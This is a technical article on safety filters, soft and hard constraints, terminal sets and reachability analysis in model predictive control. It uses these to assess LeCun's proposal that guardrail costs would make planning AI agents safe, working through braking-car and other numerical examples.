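# Safety filters and hard constraints in model predictive control with learned dynamics

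## Guardrail costs as a control problem

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a machine by making a new plan at each time step. A computer starts from the machine's current state, uses a model to predict the results of different action sequences over a limited period, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. It carries out the first action in that sequence, then plans again. Engineers developed the method for oil refineries and chemical plants in the 1970s and 1980s, and now also use it for drones, cars and walking robots.

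Such machines have limits they must not cross, like the pressure a vessel can bear or the edge of a road. An engineer can write a limit into the planning problem as a hard constraint, which every accepted plan must satisfy regardless of the task reward. Or the engineer can add a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each proposed action while the machine is running and replaces it if it would lead to failure. Both need a way to predict what an action will lead to, usually a model. Engineers used to derive this model mostly from physics, but increasingly they fit it to data and call it learned dynamics or, in machine learning, a world model.

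### LeCun's objective-driven agent

Yann LeCun has proposed making general AI agents safe in much the same way. He received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs (Brown University, 2026). His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes an agent that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The designers hard-wire part of that cost, and training cannot change that part.

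LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a talk at MIT, breaks the agent into parts. A perception module turns images or text into a compact internal description of the world, the latent state. A world model predicts the latent state that would follow an imagined action, and by running it again on its own output the agent obtains a whole predicted trajectory. A task objective measures how far the end of that trajectory lies from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which LeCun defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", apply to every state along the way. In symbols, for a plan of H steps (H is the horizon), the agent looks for the actions that minimise

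J = T(x(H)) + Σ G_i(x(k)), summed over all guardrails i and all steps k = 1, …, H,

where T is the task cost, each G_i is a guardrail cost with a weight that fixes how much task progress the planner will give up for it, and x(k) is the state predicted for step k. The search itself can use gradient descent, dynamic programming or tree search. The agent then carries out the first action or the first few, and starts again.

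LeCun remarks that this scheme is "identical to Model Predictive Control (MPC)". The loop does match MPC, with a model, a finite horizon, a cost summed over a trajectory, and replanning. He also intends the scheme to apply well beyond machines that move. In his slides, he applies it at several levels of abstraction at once, so that an agent travelling from New York to Paris would plan the flight at one level and the taxi at another, with guardrails at each. He also applies it to chatbots, which would plan an internal representation of an answer under guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style before turning the plan into words. LeCun adds that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". He lists planning with inaccurate world models among the unsolved problems, in particular how to prevent bad plans in parts of the space where the model is uncertain.

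The proposal has changed little since. In *World Models*, the slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) describes agents that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails" and states that "guardrail objectives implement safety constraints". The slides present guardrails as both constraints and costs. In optimisation, "subject to" introduces a constraint, which must hold regardless of any gain elsewhere, but the diagrams still show guardrail costs next to a task cost. LeCun calls world models "an old idea in optimal control", points to a gradient procedure that Kelley and Bryson worked out around 1962, and advises his colleagues to abandon reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, in favour of MPC. The slides also cover robots that already plan with learned world models. In the diagram for one such system, DINO-WM, the only cost is the distance between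 the predicted final state and the target state, so it illustrates the planning part of the proposal but does not test the guardrails.

LeCun made his most recent statement in Seoul on 12 October 2026, after a run of security incidents involving AI agents. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026) reports that he expects objective-driven systems to evaluate safety constraints before they act. He concedes that this is not technically simple but holds that engineering can solve it. According to Digital Watch's summary, *Steering the future of AI*, he had earlier argued that built-in guardrails would make such systems safe by construction, and compared the level of risk to that of air travel.

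Control engineers have studied for decades whether guardrails work when the agent is a model predictive controller. Their definitions are precise enough to show what a guarantee would have to contain.

### State, dynamics and the failure set

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of safety methods for autonomous robots, put the definitions into a common form. The state x is a collection of variables that suffices to describe the system now and to predict what it does next. It covers the surroundings as well as the machine, so for a car in traffic it includes the positions and speeds of the other cars. The action u, or control input, is what the controller can set at each time step, such as a braking force. The disturbance w gathers up everything that the model does not predict: a gust of wind, a worn motor, and also plain error in the model. (Hsu and colleagues write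 it as d, a letter that the example of the car needs for a distance.) The dynamics are then a function f that gives the next state:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), with w(k) in a set D.

LeCun defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action, which is this function without its last argument.

Hsu and colleagues point out that an equation of this form exists for any recorded history of any system. One can always let the next state equal the disturbance and let D contain every possible state. Such a model is never wrong, but it can't be used to guarantee safety, because the next state might be a crash whatever the controller does. The value of a safety claim therefore depends on how small D is and on the grounds for believing that the real disturbances stay inside it.

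The failure set F contains the states that the system must never enter. For a drone, these might be all the states in which it touches an obstacle. The state x(k) must stay outside F at every future step, but no planner can check infinitely many steps one by one. Control engineers avoid this problem by using controlled invariance. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) keeps the system inside the set once it is there. A controlled-invariant set that shares no states with F is a safe set. The planner then only has to check that the next step stays in the safe set, because from every state in the set some action keeps the system inside it.

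Safe sets are easy to find but often useless. A robot standing still where nothing touches it is in a safe set, since it can stay there forever by never moving, but Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot may not satisfy some customers. Engineers want the maximal safe set, Ω*, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for all time.

### The braking car

A car drives straight at a wall. Its state is the gap d to the wall and the speed v. Its action is a deceleration between zero and a maximum a. The failure set is the set of states with d < 0, in which the front of the car has gone past the wall's surface.

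Under full braking the car needs a time v/a to stop and covers v²/(2a) while it does so. It can avoid the wall if and only if

d ≥ v²/(2a).

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a maximum braking deceleration of 8 m/s², the car needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop. If it is 20 m from the wall at that speed, it has not yet collided, so its state is outside the failure set F. The state is still unsafe, because even under full braking the car reaches the wall after about 1.4 seconds, at roughly 9 m/s. Hsu and colleagues warn against assuming that every state outside the failure set is safe, using the example of a drone that has not yet collided but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

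The states with d ≥ v²/(2a) form a safe set. If the car brakes fully for a time τ and has not yet stopped, its speed falls to v − aτ and the gap shrinks to d − vτ + aτ²/2. The new stopping distance is (v − aτ)²/(2a) = v²/(2a) − vτ + aτ²/2. The gap and the stopping distance have shrunk by the same amount, so the margin between them does not change. A car that starts with a margin of zero or more therefore keeps it until it stops. This is also the maximal safe set, because when the margin is negative, even full braking, the car's best option, does not make up the deficit.

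A guardrail cost on the failure itself, d < 0, penalises crashes that the planner predicts within its horizon. A cost on a negative margin, d < v²/(2a), penalises losing the ability to avoid a crash. This loss happens before the crash, so the planner can predict it while there is still time to prevent the crash. For the car, the second condition can be derived from the first with simple algebra, but nobody has the corresponding formula for a general agent. LeCun's slides place guardrail costs on predicted states without distinguishing the two conditions.

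### What a guarantee can promise

So far we have assumed that the car has perfect brakes and a dry road. Once we include the disturbance, "safe" can have several meanings, some much stronger than others.

A robust guarantee requires the controller to keep the system out of F for every sequence of disturbances that the set D allows. Suppose that a car's maximum braking varies with tyres and road surface, and that the engineer specifies a range of 6 to 8 m/s². The car must then plan for 6 m/s², which increases the gap it needs at 20 m/s from 25 m to 400/12, or about 33 m. It must keep the extra 8 m even on ordinary days when the brakes deliver 8 m/s². On ice, where they might deliver 2 m/s², the car would need 100 m, but the guarantee does not cover ice because 2 m/s² lies outside the range.

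A probabilistic guarantee replaces the set with a distribution and ensures that the system stays out of F with probability at least 1 − δ. If the brakes fall short of 6 m/s² on one stop in a thousand, the same 33 m are enough on at least 99.9 percent of stops. Hsu and colleagues stress that when δ is above zero, failures may occur even if every modelling assumption holds. Some methods bound the chance of failure at each time step rather than over the whole run, which is a much weaker guarantee for the same δ. At ten decisions per second, a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per step, independent from step to step, leaves only about 37 percent of 100-second drives free of failure.

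Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where uncertainty is high and the stakes are limited, but are wary of them for cars. Dangerous events on the road are often rare because they are extreme, and a guarantee with a small δ can still fail to cover them. If the one stop in a thousand with poor braking always happens on an icy morning, a car that meets its 99.9 percent guarantee may still hit the wall on most icy mornings.

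Purely empirical assurance comes from running the system many times and counting the failures, without making any claim about mechanism. After 1,000 stops without a collision, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, provided that future stops resemble the tested ones and nobody has altered the car. Many learned controllers have only this kind of assurance. Hsu and colleagues write that data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees.

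LeCun's 2023 slides allow for the stronger kinds of guarantee. He adds variables to the world model to represent whatever it cannot predict, and suggests that the planner either sample them from a distribution or sweep them through a set, and plan for the average or the worst case. Sampling points towards a probabilistic guarantee, while a sweep combined with worst-case planning is the robust formulation. These variables range over the futures that the model represents as plausible, unlike the disturbance w, in which Hsu and colleagues include the model's own errors. Even a thorough sweep will therefore miss any outcome that a learned model wrongly excludes.

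### The conditions attached

A formal safety guarantee establishes conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. Critics sometimes object that such guarantees aim for "absolute safety", an impossible standard, which Hsu and colleagues call a fundamental misinterpretation. Developers of self-driving cars call the conditions of a guarantee the operational design domain. It may restrict the weather, the region, the time of day or the kind of road. It also includes the model of uncertainty, so "braking between 6 and 8 m/s²" is part of the car's domain just as "no snow" is.

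The inequality for the braking car guarantees safety only if the wall does not move, the road is level, the brakes respond at once with at least the stated force, and the sensors report gap and speed correctly. If the distance sensor can be off by a metre, the car needs an extra metre of gap. Most work on safe control, including the review by Hsu and colleagues, starts by assuming that the controller knows the state exactly and treats imperfect perception as an extension. This assumption matters more for an agent that plans over latent states, because a neural network computes those states from raw images or text, and the designer has to find the failure set among them.

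LeCun's comparison with aircraft fits this account better than the phrase "safe by construction" does. Manufacturers certify an airliner for stated weights, speeds and altitudes, and pilots keep it within those limits. Nobody has yet specified such limits for an agent meant to do any task in any setting.

### The perfect filter

For each state x, let U_s(x) be the set of actions that keep the next state inside the maximal safe set Ω* under every disturbance in D. Hsu and colleagues define a perfect, or "least-restrictive", filter as one that passes a proposed action unchanged if it belongs to U_s(x) and otherwise replaces it with an action from U_s(x).

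For example, the car might be travelling at 20 m/s, 26 m from the wall, with brakes that reliably deliver up to 8 m/s² and a controller that decides every 0.1 s. If the task policy proposes to coast, the car will be 24 m from the wall at the next decision, still at 20 m/s. That is one metre less than its stopping distance, so the filter overrides the proposal. Braking at half the maximum, 4 m/s², is enough, because it leaves a gap of 24.02 m and a speed of 19.6 m/s, for which the stopping distance is 24.01 m. Any deceleration from about 4 to 8 m/s² is therefore in U_s, and the filter would not have changed a proposal to brake at 5 m/s².

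Hsu and colleagues argue that with such a filter in place, the designer can ignore safety when designing the task policy. Finding the best policy with no safety condition and running it through the filter gives the same performance as finding the best policy among those that satisfy the condition. They assume that the system starts inside Ω*. Any policy that is safe against every disturbance must stay in Ω*, because outside it no policy can rule out failure. All the actions of such a policy therefore lie in U_s(x), so the filter never changes them and the best safe policy remains available. The filter also lets only actions from U_s(x) reach the machine, so the machine does not fail even if the policy behind the filter is badly designed or still learning by trial and error. Hsu and colleagues note that filters have proved particularly useful for robots that learn on the job.

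The equality holds when the task policy is optimised with the filter in the loop. A policy optimised without the filter is just as safe once the filter is applied, but it may do its task poorly, for example by repeatedly driving at the wall and having its action overridden.

The separation also lets the two parts of the system treat uncertainty differently. Hsu and colleagues point out that the task policy can minimise an expected cost under typical conditions while the safety condition covers the worst case in D. In LeCun's diagrams, a single search handles both the task and the guardrails, and evaluates both on the same predicted states. An error in the world model that gives a dangerous plan a low task cost can therefore give it a low guardrail cost too. A filter avoids this only if it has a better model of its own or a bound on the shared model's error. The proposition assumes that the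 filter has Ω* and the right D.

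## Soft penalties, hard constraints and the end of the planning horizon

The perfect filter relies on the maximal safe set Ω*, which engineers can seldom compute. Model predictive control can instead use a small known safe set and require every plan to end inside it. This requirement protects the machine only if the planner rejects every plan that violates it. If the planner only penalizes violations, it may still choose a plan that ends outside the set.

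### The planning problem

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a textbook, describe the problem that the controller solves at each time step. Given the current state x, it chooses actions u(0), …, u(H−1) that minimise

Σ ℓ(x(k), u(k)) + V(x(H)), summed over k = 0, …, H−1,

subject to four conditions:

- x(0) = x and x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), so the plan starts where the machine is and follows the model.
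- u(k) ∈ U, the set of actions that the machine can carry out.
- x(k) ∈ X, the set of permitted states, all of which lie outside the failure set F.
- x(H) ∈ X_f, the terminal set.

The stage cost ℓ covers one time step (fuel used or time lost, for example), and the terminal cost V estimates the cost of everything after the horizon. A plan that meets all four conditions is admissible. The model has no disturbance w, so the planner treats its predictions as exact.

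An infinite horizon would give the controller the best properties, but Rawlings and colleagues consider the general infinite-horizon problem beyond current computational methods. The terminal cost and terminal set stand in for the future beyond the planning horizon.

Suppose the braking car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 s and a horizon of 3 s. Its terminal set contains the states in which it is stopped short of the wall. At each decision, the solver uses the measured gap and speed to compute the optimal admissible sequence of 30 decelerations. If the task rewards speed, the best plan is to coast for 0.5 s and then brake fully for 2.5 s, which stops the car 5 m from the wall. The car carries out only the first 0.1 s of coasting. It then measures a gap of 38 m and plans again, and the new plan also begins with 0.5 s of coasting. Every plan includes a full stop,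 but the car keeps coasting until it has to brake to stop short of the wall.

### When the task outweighs the penalty

Suppose a planner chooses the speed u of a cart, in metres per second. The task would go best at u = 2, but a safety limit requires u ≤ 1. The task cost is c(u − 2)², where c measures how much is at stake. With a hard constraint, the planner chooses u = 1 whatever the value of c.

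A designer could instead drop the constraint and add a penalty of ρ(u − 1)² whenever u is above 1. The total cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

2c(u − 2) + 2ρ(u − 1) = 0, which gives u = 1 + c/(c + ρ).

With c = 1, the cart exceeds the limit by 1/(1 + ρ). A weight of ρ = 9 leaves a violation of 0.1 and ρ = 99 leaves 0.01, but no finite weight removes it. The quadratic penalty is almost flat near the limit, so the first small step across adds almost no penalty, while the task cost falls at a rate of 2c.

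An absolute-value penalty, ρ(u − 1) for u above 1, rises at rate ρ from the limit onwards. If ρ is at least 2c, crossing the limit never improves the penalized objective, so the planner chooses exactly u = 1. Engineers call such a penalty exact. If ρ is smaller than 2c, the planner chooses u = 2 − ρ/(2c), which is above the limit.

The table shows how far the cart exceeds its limit as the stakes of the task grow and the weight stays fixed at ρ = 10.

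| Stakes c | Quadratic penalty | Absolute-value penalty | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0 |

The absolute-value penalty works perfectly up to c = 5. At c = 50 it is worse than the quadratic penalty, and the cart travels almost as fast as it would without a limit.

This matters for LeCun's guardrail costs because the designer fixes their weights before the agent receives its task, while c comes with the task. Multiplying a task cost by 50 does not change which plan is best for the task alone, so whoever specifies the task may have no reason to prefer one scale to another. But once the planner adds a guardrail cost to the task cost, the scale of the task cost determines whether the guardrail holds.

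The designer could cap the task cost. If no plan can improve the task cost by more than B, a fixed penalty larger than B for any violation always outweighs the gain, as long as an admissible plan exists. However, a fixed penalty has zero slope on both sides of the limit, so a planner that searches by gradient descent, one of the methods LeCun suggests, can't use it to find which way to move to avoid a violation.

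### The exact-penalty condition

The threshold 2c in the cart example is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable task cost falls as the designer loosens the limit. Moving the limit from 1 to 1.01, for instance, lowers the best cost from c to about 0.98c. A problem with several constraints has a multiplier for each.

*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, gives the general condition for a penalty equal to ρ times the sum of the absolute constraint violations. If ρ is larger than the absolute value of every Lagrange multiplier, then under standard regularity conditions a solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalised cost.

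This result holds only locally. In the chapter's example, the task cost is essentially −5x² and the constraint is x = 1. The multiplier has magnitude 10, so an absolute-value penalty with ρ = 100 is well above the required weight, and x = 1 has a lower total cost than any point near it. But at x = 20 the task cost is −2000 and the penalty is 1900, for a total of −100, compared with −5 at x = 1. The total falls without limit as x increases further. A planner that searches only near x = 1 will therefore satisfy the constraint, but a wider search will find lower totals that violate it.

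This cannot happen in the most common industrial case, a linear model with a suitable quadratic cost, because the penalised problem has only one minimum. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, study this case and still call the condition impractical, because nobody knows the multipliers in advance. The multipliers also change as the machine moves. The multiplier for the wall is zero while the car is too far away for the wall to affect its best plan, and can be large when the car is closer.

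Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, proposed a way to calculate how large the weight must be. According to Wu and Braatz, the engineer must first choose a bounded region of states and then solve a series of linear programs. They find this complicated and suggest tuning the weight by hand, like any other weight in the cost.

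Choosing a very large weight as a precaution causes other problems. Nocedal and Wright explain that with a quadratic penalty, the minimisation becomes numerically harder as the weight grows. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear penalty is also harmful.

### A horizon that ends too soon

Hard constraints avoid the problem of weights, but they apply only to states within the horizon. Suppose the car has a horizon of one second and no terminal set. At 20 m/s under full braking, it covers 20 − 4 = 16 m in that second and is still moving at 12 m/s at the end. The planner therefore finds an admissible plan at any gap above 16 m, even though a crash is unavoidable below 25 m.

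A planner whose objective rewards speed will use this freedom. Coasting covers 20 m in a second, so a plan to coast breaks no constraint until the car is within 20 m of the wall. By then the car is 5 m past the last point where it could have stopped.

The same thing happens with steering. If a car's steering angle fails to match the bend for a fraction of a second, the car may no longer be able to stay on the road (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, *Data-Driven Safety Filters*).

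A longer horizon solves the problem for the braking car. From 20 m/s it can stop in 2.5 s, so if a plan avoids the wall for 2.6 s, the car can still stop after the first 0.1 s of the plan. But the engineer has to know the stopping time to choose the horizon, and at 40 m/s it is 5 s. For a system whose failures develop slowly or after an unknown delay, the engineer doesn't know how long the horizon must be.

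### The terminal set and recursive feasibility

The terminal set X_f makes the guarantee independent of the length of the planning horizon. It is paired with a fallback policy κ, which assigns an action κ(x) to every state x in the set. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, require that every state in X_f is permitted, that the machine can carry out κ(x) from each of these states, and that doing so keeps the machine in X_f. For the car, X_f can be the set of states in which it stands still short of the wall, and the fallback policy is to keep the brakes on.

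These conditions imply recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof constructs the next plan from the current one.

1. Suppose that the planner has an admissible plan u(0), u(1), …, u(H−1), which leads through the states x(1), …, x(H), with x(H) in the terminal set.
2. The machine carries out u(0). If the model is exact, the machine is now in state x(1), as predicted.
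3. Drop u(0) from the plan and append the fallback action κ(x(H)). The new plan is u(1), …, u(H−1), κ(x(H)), which again has H actions.
4. The new plan passes through x(2), …, x(H), which satisfied the constraints in the old plan. Its last action is one that the machine can carry out, and leads from x(H) to another state in the terminal set.
5. The new plan is therefore admissible, so the problem has a solution at the next step. Repeating the argument covers all later steps.

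The car's first plan was to coast for 0.5 s and brake for 2.5 s. After 0.1 s, the shifted plan was to coast for 0.4 s, brake for 2.5 s and hold the brakes for another 0.1 s. The planner found a faster plan at that point and was free to choose it. The proof only requires that some admissible plan exists, so it still holds for planners that miss the optimum, provided that they keep the shifted plan available.

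A small terminal set restricts what the machine can do. With a one-second horizon and a terminal set of standstill states, the car has no admissible plan at any speed above 8 m/s, even with the wall a kilometre away, because it cannot stop within a second. Zeilinger and colleagues note that some systems would need an extremely long horizon for the problem to be solvable from a wide range of states. An engineer who knows a larger safe set can use a shorter horizon. If X_f contains every state with d ≥ v²/(2a), one second is enough for the car at any speed. If X_f is the whole of Ω*, a single step is enough, and the terminal condition becomes the test that the perfect filter applies to each action.

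LeCun's formula has no terminal set, so a plan can have a guardrail cost of zero and still end just before an unavoidable failure. To add one, the designers would need to identify situations in which the agent can remain safe indefinitely and a policy that keeps it in them.

### When no admissible plan exists

Step 2 of the proof assumes that the model is exact. Rawlings and colleagues warn that uncertainty can carry the state out of the region where the planning problem has a solution. Very small errors can do this. Suppose the car is exactly 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes fully, but for the first 0.1 s the brakes deliver 7.5 m/s² instead of 8. The gap is then 23.04 m and the stopping distance is 23.16 m. The car needs 12 cm more than it has, so no plan satisfies the constraints. Engineers can tighten the constraints in advance to leave room for such errors, but only for errors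 of a size they have anticipated.

Wu and Braatz point out that when the solver finds no admissible plan, the controller has no new action to apply, so the process runs without feedback just when something has gone wrong. The same happens if the solver takes longer than the time between two decisions.

Some controllers respond by dropping the constraints on part of the horizon until a solution appears. Zeilinger and colleagues object that this can cause large violations, and that the engineer has no means of adjusting their size. A controller can also carry out the rest of its last admissible plan, an idea that predictive filters develop. The usual industrial remedy is to soften the constraints with slack variables. If g(x) ≤ 0 describes the permitted states (for the car, g is −d), the softened problem adds a variable ε(k) for each step and becomes

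minimise [the original cost] + ρ Σ ε(k), subject to g(x(k)) ≤ ε(k) and ε(k) ≥ 0.

The objective penalizes slack, so at the optimum each slack variable ε(k) equals the amount by which the plan exceeds the limit at step k, or zero if it stays within the limit. The softened problem is therefore the same as the absolute-value penalty, written in a form that solvers handle more easily. Many engineers also add a quadratic term. Zeilinger and colleagues do so to make the controller easier to tune, and rely on the linear term for exactness.

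If every state constraint is soft, including the terminal one, any sequence of actions the machine can carry out is a possible solution, so the solver always has a plan to return. For the car that is 12 cm short, a planner with a large enough weight will brake fully and hit the wall at 1.4 m/s. *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* describes how, in linear problems, as the weight grows without bound, the softened controller finds the same optimum as the original one where an admissible plan exists and minimizes the total violation elsewhere. Softening also allowed Wu and Braatz to limit the computing time. Their algorithm's iteration count depends only on the number of constraints and the required accuracy, and their formula gives about 330 iterations for a hundred constraints and a tolerance of one in a million.

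### What "hard" means in practice

Wu and Braatz use "hard" for the physical limits of the actuators and "soft" for limits that the user places on the state. By this definition, the car's maximum deceleration is a hard constraint and the wall is a soft one. The car cannot physically exceed its maximum deceleration, but the controller only penalizes the planner for violating the limit that people care about. By contrast, Zeilinger and colleagues include bounds critical to a plant's safe operation among the limits that can be hard. They defend softening for limits that express a desired specification, where operators may tolerate a short violation after an unexpected disturbance.

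Wu and Braatz's algorithm enforces even the actuator limits with penalties. With a single weight for all constraints, the solver might keep the car off the wall by planning to brake at 10 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. Wu and Braatz therefore give the actuator limits larger weights than the state limits, so that the solver violates the state limits first. An engineer who reads that a controller has "hard constraints" would need to check the optimisation problem to see whether the planner rejects violations or only penalises them heavily.

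Softening the terminal set also breaks the shifting argument, which requires the old plan to end where the fallback policy works. Zeilinger and colleagues show that if the planner can end outside the terminal set at a penalty, the usual proof that the system settles at its target fails even with a perfect model. Their own design keeps the terminal condition hard but enlarges the terminal set to include states that violate the user's limits, provided that the actuators are strong enough to bring the system back. They prove that, without disturbances, the system then returns to its target after a violation. This helps when a violation is reversible, such as a reactor running a few degrees too hot for a minute, but not when it causes irreversible damage, such as a car crash.

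## Computing the largest safe set, and why dimension defeats it

If a planner's terminal set is the whole of Ω*, the planner needs to look only one step ahead. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard way to compute Ω*. It handles nonlinear dynamics and bounded disturbances, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and most robots have too many for it to be practical.

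### A game against the disturbance

The method treats safety as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent. The controller picks actions to keep the system out of the failure set F, and the opponent picks disturbances from D to drive it in. If the controller can win from a given state against the best possible opponent, it can keep the system out of F from that state under any disturbance in D.

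Rufus Isaacs pioneered the theory of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s. As Hsu and colleagues explain, he showed that a game with a winner and a loser can be replaced by a game with a score. In a chase, the score is the smallest distance between the pursuer and the evader. In a safety problem, it is the smallest margin during the run. A margin function g(x) measures how far the state is from the failure set, and is negative inside it. (In the softened planning problem, g had the opposite sign.) For the braking car, g is the gap d.

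The safety value function V(x) is the score that results from state x when both players do their best. A computer finds it by working backwards from the end of a horizon of H steps. At the end, V_H(x) = g(x). For each earlier step,

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, w)) }.

The controller chooses u first, and the opponent then picks the worst w for that action. Taking the minimum with g(x) keeps the worst margin, so a run that enters the failure set and leaves it still has a negative score. The computer repeats the step until the values stop changing. The maximal safe set Ω* consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0, and the best safety policy π* picks the action with the highest worst-case value.

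The braking car starts at 20 m/s, 20 m from the wall. With a one-second horizon, full braking leaves a gap of 4 m, so the value is 4. With two seconds the value is −4, and from 2.5 s onwards it stays at −5, because the car has stopped 5 m past the wall's position. If the horizon is long enough for the car to stop, V = d − v²/(2a), the margin we found earlier by algebra. If the brakes can deliver anything from 6 to 8 m/s², the opponent always picks 6.

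Given V, the perfect filter passes the task policy's action if V is at least zero at the next state for every disturbance in D, and otherwise applies π*(x). It intervenes only near the boundary of Ω*, but it does so abruptly. Wabersich and colleagues simulate such a switching filter on an inverted pendulum, with a task controller that keeps pushing towards the limits. Each time the pendulum reaches the boundary of the safe set, the filter hands control to a stabilising controller for 0.01 s, and the motor torque chatters. Control barrier functions avoid this by intervening gradually.

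The safe set in this simulation comes from a linear controller and covers only a small part of the permitted states. Wabersich and colleagues then compute V on a grid to obtain a larger safe set.

### The cost of a grid

A computer can't store V for infinitely many states, so it stores the values at grid points and interpolates between them. With 101 points per state variable and 4 bytes per value, n variables need 4 × 101ⁿ bytes.

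| State variables | Example | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pendulum (angle and angular velocity) | 41 kB |
| 3 | Two vehicles, described by their relative position and heading | 4 MB |
| 5 | Race car | 42 GB |
| 6 | Two vehicles, each with its own position and heading | 4.2 TB |
| 9 | Three such vehicles | 4.4 million TB |
| 13 | Quadrotor drone | 455 trillion TB |

Each additional variable multiplies the memory by 101. It multiplies the computing time by the same factor, because the computer must solve the max-min problem at every grid point and time step. Engineers call this the curse of dimensionality. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, put it at five and mention attempts at seven on very coarse grids, where numerical errors quickly built up. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained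 Model Predictive Control* (2026) still describes grid methods as accurate typically below six dimensions and intractable above that. Coarser grids help little, since with 40 variables even two points per variable give 1.1 trillion grid points, about as many as the six-variable grid in the table.

### Simpler shapes

A grid can represent a safe set of any shape. If the dynamics are linear, the engineer can instead describe the set as a polytope, a region with flat faces, and store only the faces. Bansal and Tomlin note that methods using polytopes, ellipsoids and similar shapes have succeeded on high-dimensional linear systems. They cite a paper on verifying some with up to a billion dimensions, so dimension alone is not the obstacle. For nonlinear dynamics, however, these methods often have to use a linear approximation and allow for its error, which can make the estimated unsafe region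 far too large. Polytopes can also have far more corners than faces. A box in 40 dimensions has 80 faces but 1.1 trillion corners, so the work of an algorithm that lists corners can grow exponentially with dimension, as it does with a grid.

Sum-of-squares methods describe the safe set with a polynomial. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can't be negative, so a computer can prove an inequality for all states at once by finding the squares. These methods work for polynomial dynamics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, note that the optimisation problem grows rapidly with the number of state variables and the degree of the polynomial. The solver has to find a square matrix with one row for every product of variables whose degree is at most half that of the polynomial. For a polynomial of degree 8, the matrix has 210 rows with six variables and 91,390 rows with 36.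 The larger matrix has more than four billion distinct entries.

### Splitting the system into parts

Dividing a large problem into smaller ones also saves memory. Two vehicles have six state variables between them, but only their relative position and heading matter for a collision, so a three-variable grid is enough. For three vehicles, the usual approach is to solve for each pair and treat a state as unsafe if any pair is unsafe.

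Bansal and Tomlin give an example in which the pairwise method labels unsafe starting positions as safe. A pursuer tries to make two other vehicles crash, either into itself or into each other. From some positions, each of the two could escape if it had only one other vehicle to avoid, but its escape route takes it into the path of the third, so the pursuer can force a collision. Finding this error requires solving the full nine-variable problem.

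### Replacing the grid with a neural network

Bansal and Tomlin solve that problem with DeepReach, which represents V as a neural network whose inputs are a state and a time. In continuous time the recursion becomes a differential equation,

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w), g(x) − V } = 0,

with V = g at the final time. Here f gives the rate of change of the state. Training picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It starts at the final time, where the correct values are known, and works backwards.

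On a single graphics processor, training took 16 hours for two vehicles in relative coordinates, 17 hours for the six-variable version, 20 hours for three vehicles, and 25 hours for a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass a stranded one. A grid would have needed 101 times as much memory for each added variable. On the three-variable problem, which has a known solution, the network put 0.43 percent of the volume on the wrong side of the boundary. Bansal and Tomlin say that a learned network will inevitably make errors, so a theoretical guarantee is difficult. They don't expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, and suggest that it works because the value functions of many common robots have a simple underlying structure.

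An error in V that affects only a small volume of states can still be serious, because a filter relies on V at the boundary of the safe set. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepReach with two successors and its own new solver. It sampled a million starting states and counted how many of those labelled safe led to failure under the network's own controller. On a model of a drone moving vertically, DeepReach labelled almost every state safe, and 81 percent of those labels were wrong. On a quadrotor with 13 state variables, 3.7 percent of its safe labels were wrong. A successor that also trains on simulated trajectories reduced this to 0.14 percent.

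The same successor had the lowest error, 0.25 percent, on a 40-variable test system. This system has a nearly exact solution, so Lee and colleagues could also compare the boundaries on 100 two-dimensional slices through the state space. On 72 slices, the successor's boundary had the wrong number of curves, and on 9 there was no boundary at all. Such slices fill a negligible part of a 40-dimensional space, so mistakes on them barely affect the volume error. Lee and colleagues' own solver found a boundary on every slice and had the wrong number of curves on 27, but 3 percent of the states it labeled safe were unsafe. The quadrotor has no reference solution, so they could not check its boundary this way.

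### Learning from trial and error

DeepReach needs the equations of motion. Reinforcement learning can estimate V from recorded steps alone, but the recursion is a poor training target because it has more than one solution. For example, if g is never below −10, the constant function V = −10 satisfies the recursion everywhere, although it labels every state unsafe.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Without a disturbance, their safety Bellman equation is

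V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

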